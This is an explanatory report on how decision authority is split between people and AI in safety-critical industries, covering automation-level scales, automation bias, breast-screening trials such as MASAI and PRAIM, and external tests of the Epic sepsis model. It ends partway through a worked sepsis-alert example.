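# How authority is divided between people and AI in safety-critical industries

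## Assistance, shared control and full automation

Hospitals, cars, aircraft and factories now use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions that can injure or kill people. Some systems only give a doctor a score, some steer a car while the driver watches, and some drive a taxi with nobody at the wheel. These arrangements differ in who holds authority, meaning the power to make a decision take effect, including the power to overrule the other party. Psychologists and engineers studied how to divide authority between people and machines long before today's AI, mostly in cockpits and industrial control rooms, and much of what they learned still applies.

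*Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) defines a safety-critical industry as one where safety is paramount and a failure may kill or seriously injure people, badly damage the environment, or harm equipment and property. Its examples are construction, healthcare, energy, aviation, space and transport. Because the definition applies to whole industries, it includes systems such as a hospital's appointment software, whose mistakes rarely hurt anyone. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing a job that a person used to do. This makes automation a broader category than AI, since it includes a 1970s autopilot as well as a neural network.

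### The three roles

Parking a car shows how authority can move between a person and AI. Suppose the car has cameras and software that can estimate whether it will fit into a gap.

The first arrangement is AI-assisted decision-making, in which the AI gives a score, warning or recommendation and a person makes the final decision. The software measures the gap and shows a green line on the dashboard screen, but the driver decides whether to park and turns the wheel. A driver who thinks the gap is too tight drives on. Breast screening works this way where AI advises and radiologists decide which women to call back.

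In collaborative control, a person and a machine both act on the same task, at the same time or in turns. For example, software may steer a car while the driver works the pedals. It is harder to tell who has authority in this arrangement. Either party can override the other, which means cancelling or replacing the other's decision or action. The driver can grab the wheel, and an automatic emergency system may brake while the driver is pressing the accelerator.

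Under full automation, the machine decides and acts within set limits, and no person has to approve its actions or stand ready to take over. Driverless taxis are the best-known example. Another is a car that parks itself after the driver gets out at the entrance to a garage. That car may be able to park only in this garage and at walking pace. Engineers call such limits on roads, speeds and weather the system's operational design domain.

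The same cameras and software could be used in all three arrangements. Manufacturers, employers and regulators decide a system's role, whatever it is capable of. A car that can park itself is still an assistant if its maker leaves the steering to the driver. People can also keep formal authority but largely stop using it, as when a driver gets used to following the green guide line on the parking display without looking round.

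### Four functions, each with its own degree of automation

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known early scale for grading these arrangements, as part of their work on remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the lowest of its ten levels, the person does everything. Further up, the computer suggests one option. At the next level it carries out that option if the person approves, and one level higher it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. At the highest level, the computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

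A single ladder hides which part of the job the machine is doing. Sheridan himself helped to repair this. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions that mirror four stages of human information processing:

- gathering information, which means sensing and registering the input, as eyes and ears do;
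- analysing it, which covers holding it in memory and drawing inferences from it;
- deciding, which means selecting one of the alternatives;
- acting, which means carrying out the choice.

Designers can automate each of four functions to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. A system can therefore be rated on each function instead of being given a single overall level of automation. A parking assistant that shows the driver a green line has high automation for gathering and analysis, low automation for deciding and none for acting. A car that parks itself in a garage with nobody inside has high automation for all four.

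The four settings separate cases that a single number would treat as the same. When a driver follows every instruction from a satellite navigation system, the machine chooses the route and the person carries it out. An aircraft assistant can do the opposite, with the pilot deciding to land and the software setting up the aircraft for the approach. Both systems could loosely be called "half automated", but they will go wrong in different ways. The navigation system can pick a bad road, while the assistant can make mistakes in carrying out a sound decision or efficiently carry out a bad one.

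The model is also meant as a design tool. To choose a setting, designers should first consider how the automation would change the operator's workload, grasp of the situation, vigilance and skill, and then consider its reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. Parasuraman and colleagues give the reason for this order in the abstract, where they observe that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. If that is right, a designer cannot work out what the operator will have to do by subtracting the machine's tasks from the old job description.

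### Levels for cars and for aircraft

Industry and regulators kept using levels anyway. The usual scale for cars is J3016, a standard from the vehicle engineering body SAE International, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch constantly. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must respond when the car requests a handover, the transfer of control from machine to person. The fallback is the person or system that must bring the situation to safety when the automation reaches its limits. At Level 4 the fallback is the car itself, so it needs no driver within its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to drive in. Level 5 removes the restriction to those conditions.

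The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, has a separate scale for AI. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, EASA starts from the four functions and sorts systems by the authority left to the "end user", such as a pilot or an air traffic controller. In a *directed* system, the user can cross-check every decision and stop every action. A *supervised* system takes some decisions with relative independence, but the user can still intervene in any action. In a *safeguarded* system, the user can override selected decisions when safety requires it, after an alert. A *non-supervised* system has no user who could override it.

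Lined up by what is left for the person to do, the two scales match only roughly:

| What is left for the person | SAE level (cars) | EASA level (aviation) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole task; software at most informs or warns | 0 | 0 (background analysis, no direct user); 1A (informs the user) |
| Choosing, with software's help, what to do | none | 1B |
| Watching throughout, with power to overrule everything | 1 (car steers or controls speed); 2 (car does both) | 2A (directed) |
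| Sharing decisions with the software, with power to stop any action | none | 2B (supervised) |
| Responding to a request or an alert | 3 | 3A (safeguarded) |
| Nothing, within set conditions | 4 | 3B (non-supervised) |
| Nothing, in any conditions a driver could manage | 5 | none |

The largest mismatch is hidden in the row for requests and alerts. At SAE Level 3, a driver has to take over the driving when requested. In EASA's example for Level 3A, an operator supervises a fleet of drones and, after an alert, terminates the operation of one of them, but never has to fly one. Driverless taxis with remote staff are at SAE Level 4 because nobody has to take over the driving, yet the staff's role looks rather like that of EASA's drone supervisor.

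The boundaries between levels on EASA's scale are not entirely clear either. The concept paper puts software that automatically carries out a pilot's own decision at Level 2A, but a note to the same guidance allows for some automatic action at Level 1 and treats it as irrelevant to the classification. An applicant with a borderline product would have to argue which level applies, and EASA wants the higher one if there is doubt.

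Issue 02 gave guidance for Levels 1 and 2 and only outlined Level 3. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3, "advanced automation", where the end user is at a distance or absent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, EASA proposes two kinds of oversight for this level. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent system does the monitoring in place of a person. If the final text keeps delegated oversight, "human oversight" in aviation will include arrangements in which no person is monitoring at the time.

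Who is responsible at each level is less settled than the levels themselves. EASA treats accountability at Levels 1 and 2 as unchanged from current practice, because the end user keeps oversight throughout. In 2024 it said that the transfer of authority at Level 3 would need specific thought. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still listed as a question for regulators who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation.

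### What researchers have studied

Published research on people working with AI in these industries mostly covers AI that assists people. Bach and her co-authors, three of whom work for the Norwegian assurance company DNV, searched four databases and found 640 articles. Screening titles and abstracts left 144, and reading those in full left 24. They then sorted the 24 systems by how much decision-making authority each had.

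Sixteen systems assisted a person's decision, nearly all of them in healthcare. Four were collaborative, with drivers or robot operators as the human party, and here Bach and colleagues describe person and machine as having equal authority over when to hand over control or how to drive. Two were tools under human control: a chatbot that trained construction workers to notice hazards, and a swarm of small drones for rescue missions. The last two were "emotional AI", social robots that respond to a user's feelings. One led older patients through exercises and the other helped people with Parkinson's disease sort their medication. (Emotional AI is an odd fit in a list of degrees of authority, since the label describes what the robot is for. Both robots had very little power to decide anything.)

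None of the 24 was fully automated, but this is not evidence that full automation is rare. The review included only studies in which people directly used the system, so one that runs without a user could hardly have qualified. The reviewers give the absence of users as the most important reason for excluding articles. They do allow for fully automated systems in principle, suggesting that roles lie on a scale from entirely human to entirely machine agency, and that one goal may involve tasks at several points along it.

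The sample has other limits. About 71% of the articles came from healthcare, and half of the studies took place in the United States or China. Studies had between 4 and 129 users, with a mean of about 27. The reviewers rated each system's technological maturity on a nine-point scale. No system reached the top grade, proven operation, and 16 of the 24 had got no further than a laboratory test or a proof of concept. So the counts of 16, 4, 2 and 2 describe what researchers had tested with users by 2023, much of it in prototype, and are a poor guide to what hospitals and transport companies were using at the time.

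### Why the person's share gets harder

Leaving the final decision with a person protects people only if that person can use the authority well. One obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong, or to miss what it did not flag. In the parking example, one driver trusts the green line although the neighbouring car is visibly too close, and another hits a low post because the sensor gave no warning. Bach and colleagues point out that clinicians who are free to ignore a recommendation may still find it very hard to escape its influence after seeing it. One study in their review suggests letting users reach their own conclusion before the AI shows its answer.

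The other obstacle is that people who only monitor a machine lose track of the situation and respond worse when they must act. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation in a 1983 paper, which dealt mainly with chemical plants and similar processes but included some examples from aircraft.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes designers who regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. The designers make errors too, and those errors can be a major source of trouble later. They also leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, put together with little thought, and mostly consist of watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

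Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and physical skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After enough time spent only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Operators also usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, and the job then needs more skill than average.

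Knowledge of a process also fades without use, and people gain it by acting on the process and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need a picture of what the process is doing and what it will probably do next, which they have to rebuild every shift. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to do this. Someone who has to take over from an automatic system within seconds has no such picture and must act on minimal information.

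Bainbridge thought it was close to impossible for people to monitor an automated system effectively. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, she wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, operators cannot check the computer's decisions in real time, because the company installed it to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is hard to see why it should rely on that judgement here.

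She recommended that a system shut itself down where doing so is cheap and simple. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Automatic systems should fail obviously, rather than hide a growing fault by compensating for it. Operators should control the process by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator. She noted that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice.

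Most of Bainbridge's argument is reasoning from a handful of studies and from plants she knew, and it does not establish how large the effects are. However, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* re-examined the argument through case studies in three fields and concluded that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, lists out-of-the-loop control, biased human decisions and the loss of manual skill among the problems that autonomous AI may share with older automation. Neither work measures how often these problems occur with AI. Bainbridge's argument is strongest for rare failures in systems that otherwise run well. A radiologist who reads scans all day gets plenty of practice, so automation bias looks like the more pressing worry in that job.

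### The dispute over levels

Several researchers think levels of automation were a mistake from the start. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) list as one of the myths the belief that autonomy has a single dimension. They separate at least two meanings of the word, the ability to manage without help and freedom from outside direction. A drone that can hold its position in a gale but moves only when ordered has a lot of the first and little of the second. Both also vary with the task and the circumstances, so a designer learns very little from one number for the whole machine.

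The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that on a one-dimensional scale, more automation always means less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy* (2020), he uses separate axes for automation and human control, and argues that a design can score high on both. A phone camera sets focus and exposure automatically, while its owner chooses the subject and the moment and can adjust the result. A one-dimensional scale would place the camera next to an airbag, which is also highly automated but leaves its user no control because there is no time to exercise any.

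This is persuasive for a whole device, where the person and the software control different things, but less so for a single decision at one moment. If the driver presses the accelerator and the software applies the brake, one of them prevails, and adding a second axis doesn't change that. The four functions help here because they let a designer add automation to sensing and analysis without changing who makes the final decision. But they also have critics. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human factors, accept that models of types and levels based on human information processing may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, leaving a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation. If so, splitting one scale into four would not be enough to predict what operators will do.

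Regulators use levels for a different purpose: to tell manufacturers what evidence they must provide before a product flies. In EASA's scheme, the level helps determine which objectives an applicant must meet, along with how critical the system is to safety. The level is therefore fixed. A system that qualifies for several levels is assigned the highest, even if it only gives advice for most of the flight. SAE's levels, by contrast, apply to whichever feature is switched on, so a car can change level during a trip. EASA acknowledges this difference and describes its own classification as only a consistent reference for all fields of aviation. It reports that it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

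The reply is sound but limited. Someone can believe that a single scale is bad psychology and still want a rule about who must watch the road, much as the law sets one age for driving although people mature at different rates. But the rule cannot make the duty possible to perform. In its September 2026 paper, EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt that it is realistic for someone who has to step in after hours without an alert.

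## Breast screening where AI advises and radiologists decide

Unlike Bainbridge's operators, radiologists who read screening mammograms (breast X-rays) make a decision about every scan. This is difficult because almost all the scans are normal. In Swedish screening without AI, radiologists find about five cancers for every 1,000 women they check, so a radiologist may read a hundred scans in a row without seeing a cancer.

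European guidelines therefore recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every scan. In Germany the two work independently, while in southern Sweden the second can see what the first concluded. When a scan is hard to judge, radiologists discuss it in a consensus meeting and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, which covers more than 250,000 Danish mammograms, the first reader alone caught 63.7% of the cancers, and two readers with arbitration caught 73.9%.

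Double reading also doubles the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. A screening programme could save a lot of time if it could identify which scans need only one reader.

### One mammogram in the MASAI trial

Researchers in Sweden tried to find this out in the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. A radiographer takes two images of each breast without knowing whether AI will be involved. The hospital's image archive then randomly assigns the examination to ordinary double reading or the AI-supported procedure.

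In the AI-supported procedure, a program called Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its Dutch developer, ScreenPoint Medical, used more than 200,000 examinations to train and test it, and calibrated the scale so that roughly a tenth of women get each score. One radiologist reads examinations scored from 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. If the program fails to produce a score, as happened for 0.7% of the women, two radiologists read the examination as usual.

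The radiologist sees the score from the start, because it appears in the list of scans waiting for a reader. For scores of 8 to 10 the program also marks suspicious areas on the image, but these marks stay hidden at first. The radiologist examines the scan, then switches them on and looks again. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, show one scan with a score of 10 on which the program had highlighted a small mass with spiky edges. The radiologists recalled the woman, who turned out to have a 5-millimetre cancer that had not reached her lymph nodes. (One case cannot show whether they would have recalled her without the mark.)

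Radiologists, not the program, decide whether to recall a woman. In the trial, they were told to recall women with scores in the top 1% unless they judged the finding to be an obvious false alarm. They could also take a doubtful scan to a consensus meeting, even if the program had assigned it to a single reader.

### Who decides how closely to look

The decision to recall a woman is clearly AI-assisted, but the program alone decides how many radiologists read each scan. People chose the rule it follows, but nobody approves the result for each woman. A woman with a score of 9 gets one reader instead of the two she would get with a score of 10, although no radiologist has judged that she needs less attention. Her single reader can bring in colleagues through a consensus meeting, but has no reason to do so if the scan looks normal.

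An early analysis of the trial covered about 40,000 women in the AI group. Radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, or about one for every 5,000 scans. They found 208 among the 2,875 women with a score of 10, or one for every 14. This is a strong reason to shift readers towards scans with high scores, but it does not prove that a low score is safe, because the figures leave out any cancer that both the program and the single reader missed.

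The score can also change how a radiologist reads a scan. A radiologist who knows that a scan comes from a low-risk group may want to see a stronger sign of cancer before recalling the woman, and *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that sorting scans by risk may shift this threshold subconsciously. Lång and colleagues wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI", and expected fewer false alarms among the low scores and fewer missed cancers among the high ones. They mention but did not use a more cautious design, in which radiologists see the AI's results only at the consensus meeting.

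Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women the program placed in the extra-high-risk group, despite the instruction, and Hernström and colleagues conclude that it is important for radiologists to make the final decision. This is good evidence that radiologists will reject a false alarm, but not much evidence about whether they will resist false reassurance. To learn about the latter, the researchers had to wait for cancers that appeared after screening.

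### What the trial found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in the trial, and later excluded 19. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening detected. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

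| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

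AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in cancers found runs from 9% to 51%, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although the size of the gain is uncertain. The time saved is unknown because nobody measured it, and a radiologist might well spend longer on a scan when reading it alone.

Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread from where they started. Some in situ cancers would never cause illness, and finding those exposes women to treatment they do not need. The trial found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, where this risk is greatest.

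### The 12% in the headlines

Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome because they include the cancers that radiologists overlooked. Since AI-supported reading saves so much work, the researchers would accept it if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading, meaning that the true ratio between the two rates had to be no higher than 1.20.

The 12% comes from the observed ratio of 0.88. A different 106,000 women would have produced a somewhat different ratio, and the 95% confidence interval, from 0.65 to 1.18, gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Its upper limit is just below 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed the non-inferiority test. But the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in interval cancers to an 18% increase, including no difference (a ratio of 1).

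The ratio reflects a difference of 11 women, 82 against 93. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about two out of five trials (p = 0.41). The trial's secondary hypothesis was a reduction, and to show one, the whole confidence interval would have had to lie below 1.

Lund University's press statement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, announced "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", which is a correct count of what happened in the trial. In *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto wrote on a trade site that the findings suggest AI-supported mammography reduces these diagnoses by 12%. This wording attributes the difference to the AI, which the trial did not establish. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel's position paper, gives the same 12%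 and calls it nonsignificant. The 27% fall in aggressive subtypes that Lund also reports needs the same caution, because it is based on 43 cancers against 59. Gommers and colleagues present it only descriptively.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from the additional cancers found at screening. Screening found 338 of the 420 cancers diagnosed in the AI group, and 262 of the 355 diagnosed in the group without AI. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

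So screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Many of the other additional cancers may be ones that the next screening round would have found, and those women may benefit from earlier treatment. Some may be cancers that would never have caused illness. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that the trial's analyses did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

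The results also come from one reading centre, with 16 mostly experienced radiologists, one make of mammography machine and one version of the program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared that version with a newer one on Norwegian data. The newer version gave 93.5% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. A software update can therefore change which women get a second reader. Lång and colleagues say that hospitals adopting AI would need to monitor its performance. Many Swedish regions have already started using it, according to Lund University. For a programme short of radiologists, the case for AI is strong even without the 12%, since the trial nearly halved the number of readings and kept interval cancers within the limit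 set in advance.

### Labels, prompts and a third reader

Other researchers have kept two radiologists reading every scan. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Software from Vara, a company that employs at least one of the paper's authors, labelled "normal" the 57% of scans it rated clearly unsuspicious.

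For the most suspicious scans, the software showed a prompt only if a radiologist using it had judged the scan unsuspicious. The prompt marked the suspected area, and the radiologist had to reconsider and either accept or reject the suggestion. Eisemann and colleagues call this a safety net. It appeared for 2,233 scans, and radiologists accepted it for 1,077. The accepted prompts included 204 for women with breast cancer, about an eighth of all the cancers found in the AI group, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them anyway. Radiologists also overruled the software's "normal" label, sending 8,032 scans with that label to a consensus conference, and 20 of the women turned out to have cancer.

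Although two radiologists read every scan, the label may have affected how much attention each scan got. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on each scan with the label and 30 seconds on each unclassified one. Part of this difference would exist without any label, because a scan that shows nothing suspicious is quicker to read. The researchers could not measure reading times in the group without AI, so they cannot say how large that part is.

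In PRAIM, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%, and recalled about as many women. These rates are adjusted because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI, and the two groups differed from the start. The software rated 59% of scans as normal in the AI group and 53% in the other. Eisemann and colleagues got similar results with several methods of adjustment, but adjustment protects less well against bias than random assignment does. More than half of the additional cancers were in situ, and the 7.8% rise in invasive cancers could be due to chance. MASAI is therefore better evidence of benefit, although PRAIM was more than four times as large.

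Another option is to hide the AI's results from both radiologists until they have finished. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, did this with 15,356 women at a German screening unit. Every scan that the AI scored 10 or that either radiologist found suspicious went to a consensus conference, where the AI had no authority over the outcome.

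This arrangement found 115 cancers, including ten that both radiologists had missed. Nine of those ten were invasive, all of a type with a relatively good prognosis. The arrangement also caused more work and worry, because the conference had to consider 2,264 cases instead of 1,403 and recalled 838 women instead of 689. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists caught, four of them triple-negative, an aggressive type. Lehnen and colleagues cite these misses as a reason to keep human readers. But they counted only cancers that a radiologist or the AI had found, so their study doesn't show how many all three missed.

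The German study used almost the same version of Transpara as MASAI, and the manufacturer says that the algorithm is identical. Because people gave it different jobs, it came with 44% fewer readings in Sweden but added to the work of two radiologists in Germany. A screening programme can also let AI replace one of the two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, reports that this approach found 4% more cancers than ordinary double reading in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, with a confidence interval from 0% to 9%. The review also calculates an average across MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study, but advises against using it because the three studies addressed different questions.

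### When the AI is wrong

The AI in these studies was usually right. To see how radiologists respond to mistakes, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) deliberately gave them some wrong advice. In the experiment, which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten scans, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

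| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is large even for the most experienced group. Sánchez warns against applying the numbers to practice, since the AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Choosing the wrong category also does not always lead to the wrong care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation with radiology residents. Early-stage residents who received correct AI advice chose the right category for only 44% of malignant cases but the right next step for 92%.

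That simulation also suggests that experience protects radiologists better than Dratsch and colleagues found. Misleading advice nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant cases, while the accuracy of residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation stayed about the same. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found a similar pattern in brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of cases rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. The experiment was small, with nine readers and 20 cases, but it gives some support to MASAI's rule that only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read scans alone.

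The AI's more dangerous mistake may be failing to flag a cancer, because nothing on the screen then prompts the radiologist to look again. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, imagine a radiologist in a busy session who sees that the AI has marked nothing, quickly signs the scan off as normal and misses a small tumour. An eye-tracking study of ten British screening readers, which Sánchez also reviews, found a similar effect. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI's prompts and 39% with them. The researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so the study shows how an AI miss can affect a reader but not how often this happens.

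In the MASAI trial, low AI scores may have led some radiologists to overlook cancers they would otherwise have seen. If so, gains elsewhere offset any harm enough to keep the total number of interval cancers within the accepted margin. But Lång and colleagues themselves warn that good results may encourage over-reliance and worsen automation bias over time.

Ordinary double reading may have a similar weakness in southern Sweden, where the second radiologist can see the first one's verdict. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert.

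### Reading the scan before seeing the advice

An obvious remedy is for radiologists to reach their own conclusion first. The studies above did this to different degrees. Lehnen and colleagues hid all the AI's output until both radiologists had finished. PRAIM held back the prompt but showed the "normal" label in the list of scans, and MASAI held back the marks but showed the score. None of them compared showing the same AI's output before and after the radiologist's own reading, so they don't establish how much the order matters.

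Pilot experiments have looked at other remedies. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, gave radiologists more information to explain the AI's suggestions. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, told them that the AI's result would not be saved. Conti and colleagues also recommend explanations, along with training and standard procedures for reading. Sánchez is doubtful about explanations, which may make radiologists trust the AI more without helping them tell its good advice from its bad. The evidence on training is not encouraging either. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, those who received deliberately wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group for comparison,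 so it cannot show whether the course helped.

Even if reading first works well, it would solve only part of the problem in a scheme like MASAI's. It can protect a radiologist's judgement of the scan, but before anyone opens the scan, the program has determined whether a second radiologist will see it.

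## Sepsis warnings that hospital staff may ignore

Unlike a radiologist, who opens a scan to look for cancer, a nurse or doctor who receives a sepsis warning is usually busy with something else. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's out-of-control response to an infection. *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis* reports about 21.4 million sepsis deaths worldwide in 2021, although estimates vary widely. The early signs, such as fever and confusion, have many other possible causes, so doctors are often unsure at first whether a patient has sepsis.

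Antibiotics and fluids work best against sepsis when given early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. Septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, is even more urgent. *An Easy and Quick Risk-Stratified Early Forewarning Model for Septic Shock* cites a study in which about 80% of patients treated within the first hour survived, and mortality rose by 7.6% with each hour of delay. These figures compare patients who happened to be treated earlier with those treated later, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the gap.

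### From a patient's records to an alert

Hospital computers already hold much of the relevant information, such as age, diagnoses, laboratory results, blood pressure and nurses' observations. The Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems released in 2018, combines such data into a score. More than half of US hospitals use the company's record-keeping software. The first version of the sepsis model is a regression model, which gives each item a fixed weight and adds up the results.

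The score runs from 0 to 100 and is supposed to be the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and alerts staff if it reaches a threshold that the hospital has chosen. The model can only send alerts, and staff can respond by examining the patient, ordering tests, starting antibiotics or dismissing the alert.

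### The 2021 test in Michigan

Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before outsiders had properly checked it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, about 7%. At a threshold of 6, the model triggered alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, so even if staff looked only at each patient's first alert, they would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case.

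Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. That is true, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases. The choice of threshold also does not explain the model's poor area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on a threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

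Much of the gap comes from what each side counted as a success. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

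A later Michigan study of 77,000 patients pointed to the same weakness. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the researchers warn that the model may draw on data that enter the record only once clinicians suspect sepsis. A warning is of little use to them by then. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

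The model has also performed poorly at some hospitals other than Michigan. Tests elsewhere produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

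### Eight alerts for one case

Suppose that, at the Michigan rates, 7% of 1,000 patients develop sepsis and the model detects 33% of them. Suppose also that it raises a false alarm for 17% of the others, based on the 83% specificity that *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives for the Michigan test.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
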